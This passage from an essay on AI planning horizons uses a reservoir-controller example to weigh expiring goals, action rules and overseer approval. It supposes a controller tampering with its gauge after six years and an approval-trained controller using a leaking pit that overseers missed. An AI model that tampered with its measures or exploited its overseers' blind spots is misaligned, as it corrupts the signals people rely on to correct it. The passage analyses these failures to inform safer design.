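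A short horizon can also make waste optimal, as it did under the 30-year contract, where the best plan was to drain the reservoir in the final year. Thornley and colleagues mention a proposal to give agents goals that expire after a set time, so that the agents prefer to shut down then, but doubt that any period would be both long enough for useful work and short enough to be safe. In the gauge example, no such period exists, because tampering becomes worthwhile after six years and the dam only after 60.

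Two of the approaches above avoid this conflict by letting the objective cover the distant future while the system plans only a short way ahead. The first is to set rules about actions. A ban on unlined pits can protect the wells without requiring the controller to plan for year 30. The second is approval, which can do the same in cases that nobody has written a rule for. The council can approve the dam for what it will yield in a century, while the controller learns only from rewards that arrive within the current step. The council then has to decide how much weight to give to outcomes a century away.

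But this arrangement gives the controller little incentive to look for dangers that the council doesn't know about. If nobody realises that the pit will leak, a controller trained on approval will probably use it, while one that planned 50 years ahead with an accurate objective would avoid it. The choice therefore depends on whether the designer has more trust in the measure or in the overseers' foresight. In Go the measure is exact, so a long horizon doesn't reduce safety. Over the life of a dam, a gauge or a satisfaction score is likely to be less reliable than the overseers' foresight, which favours approval, particularly for irreversible actions.
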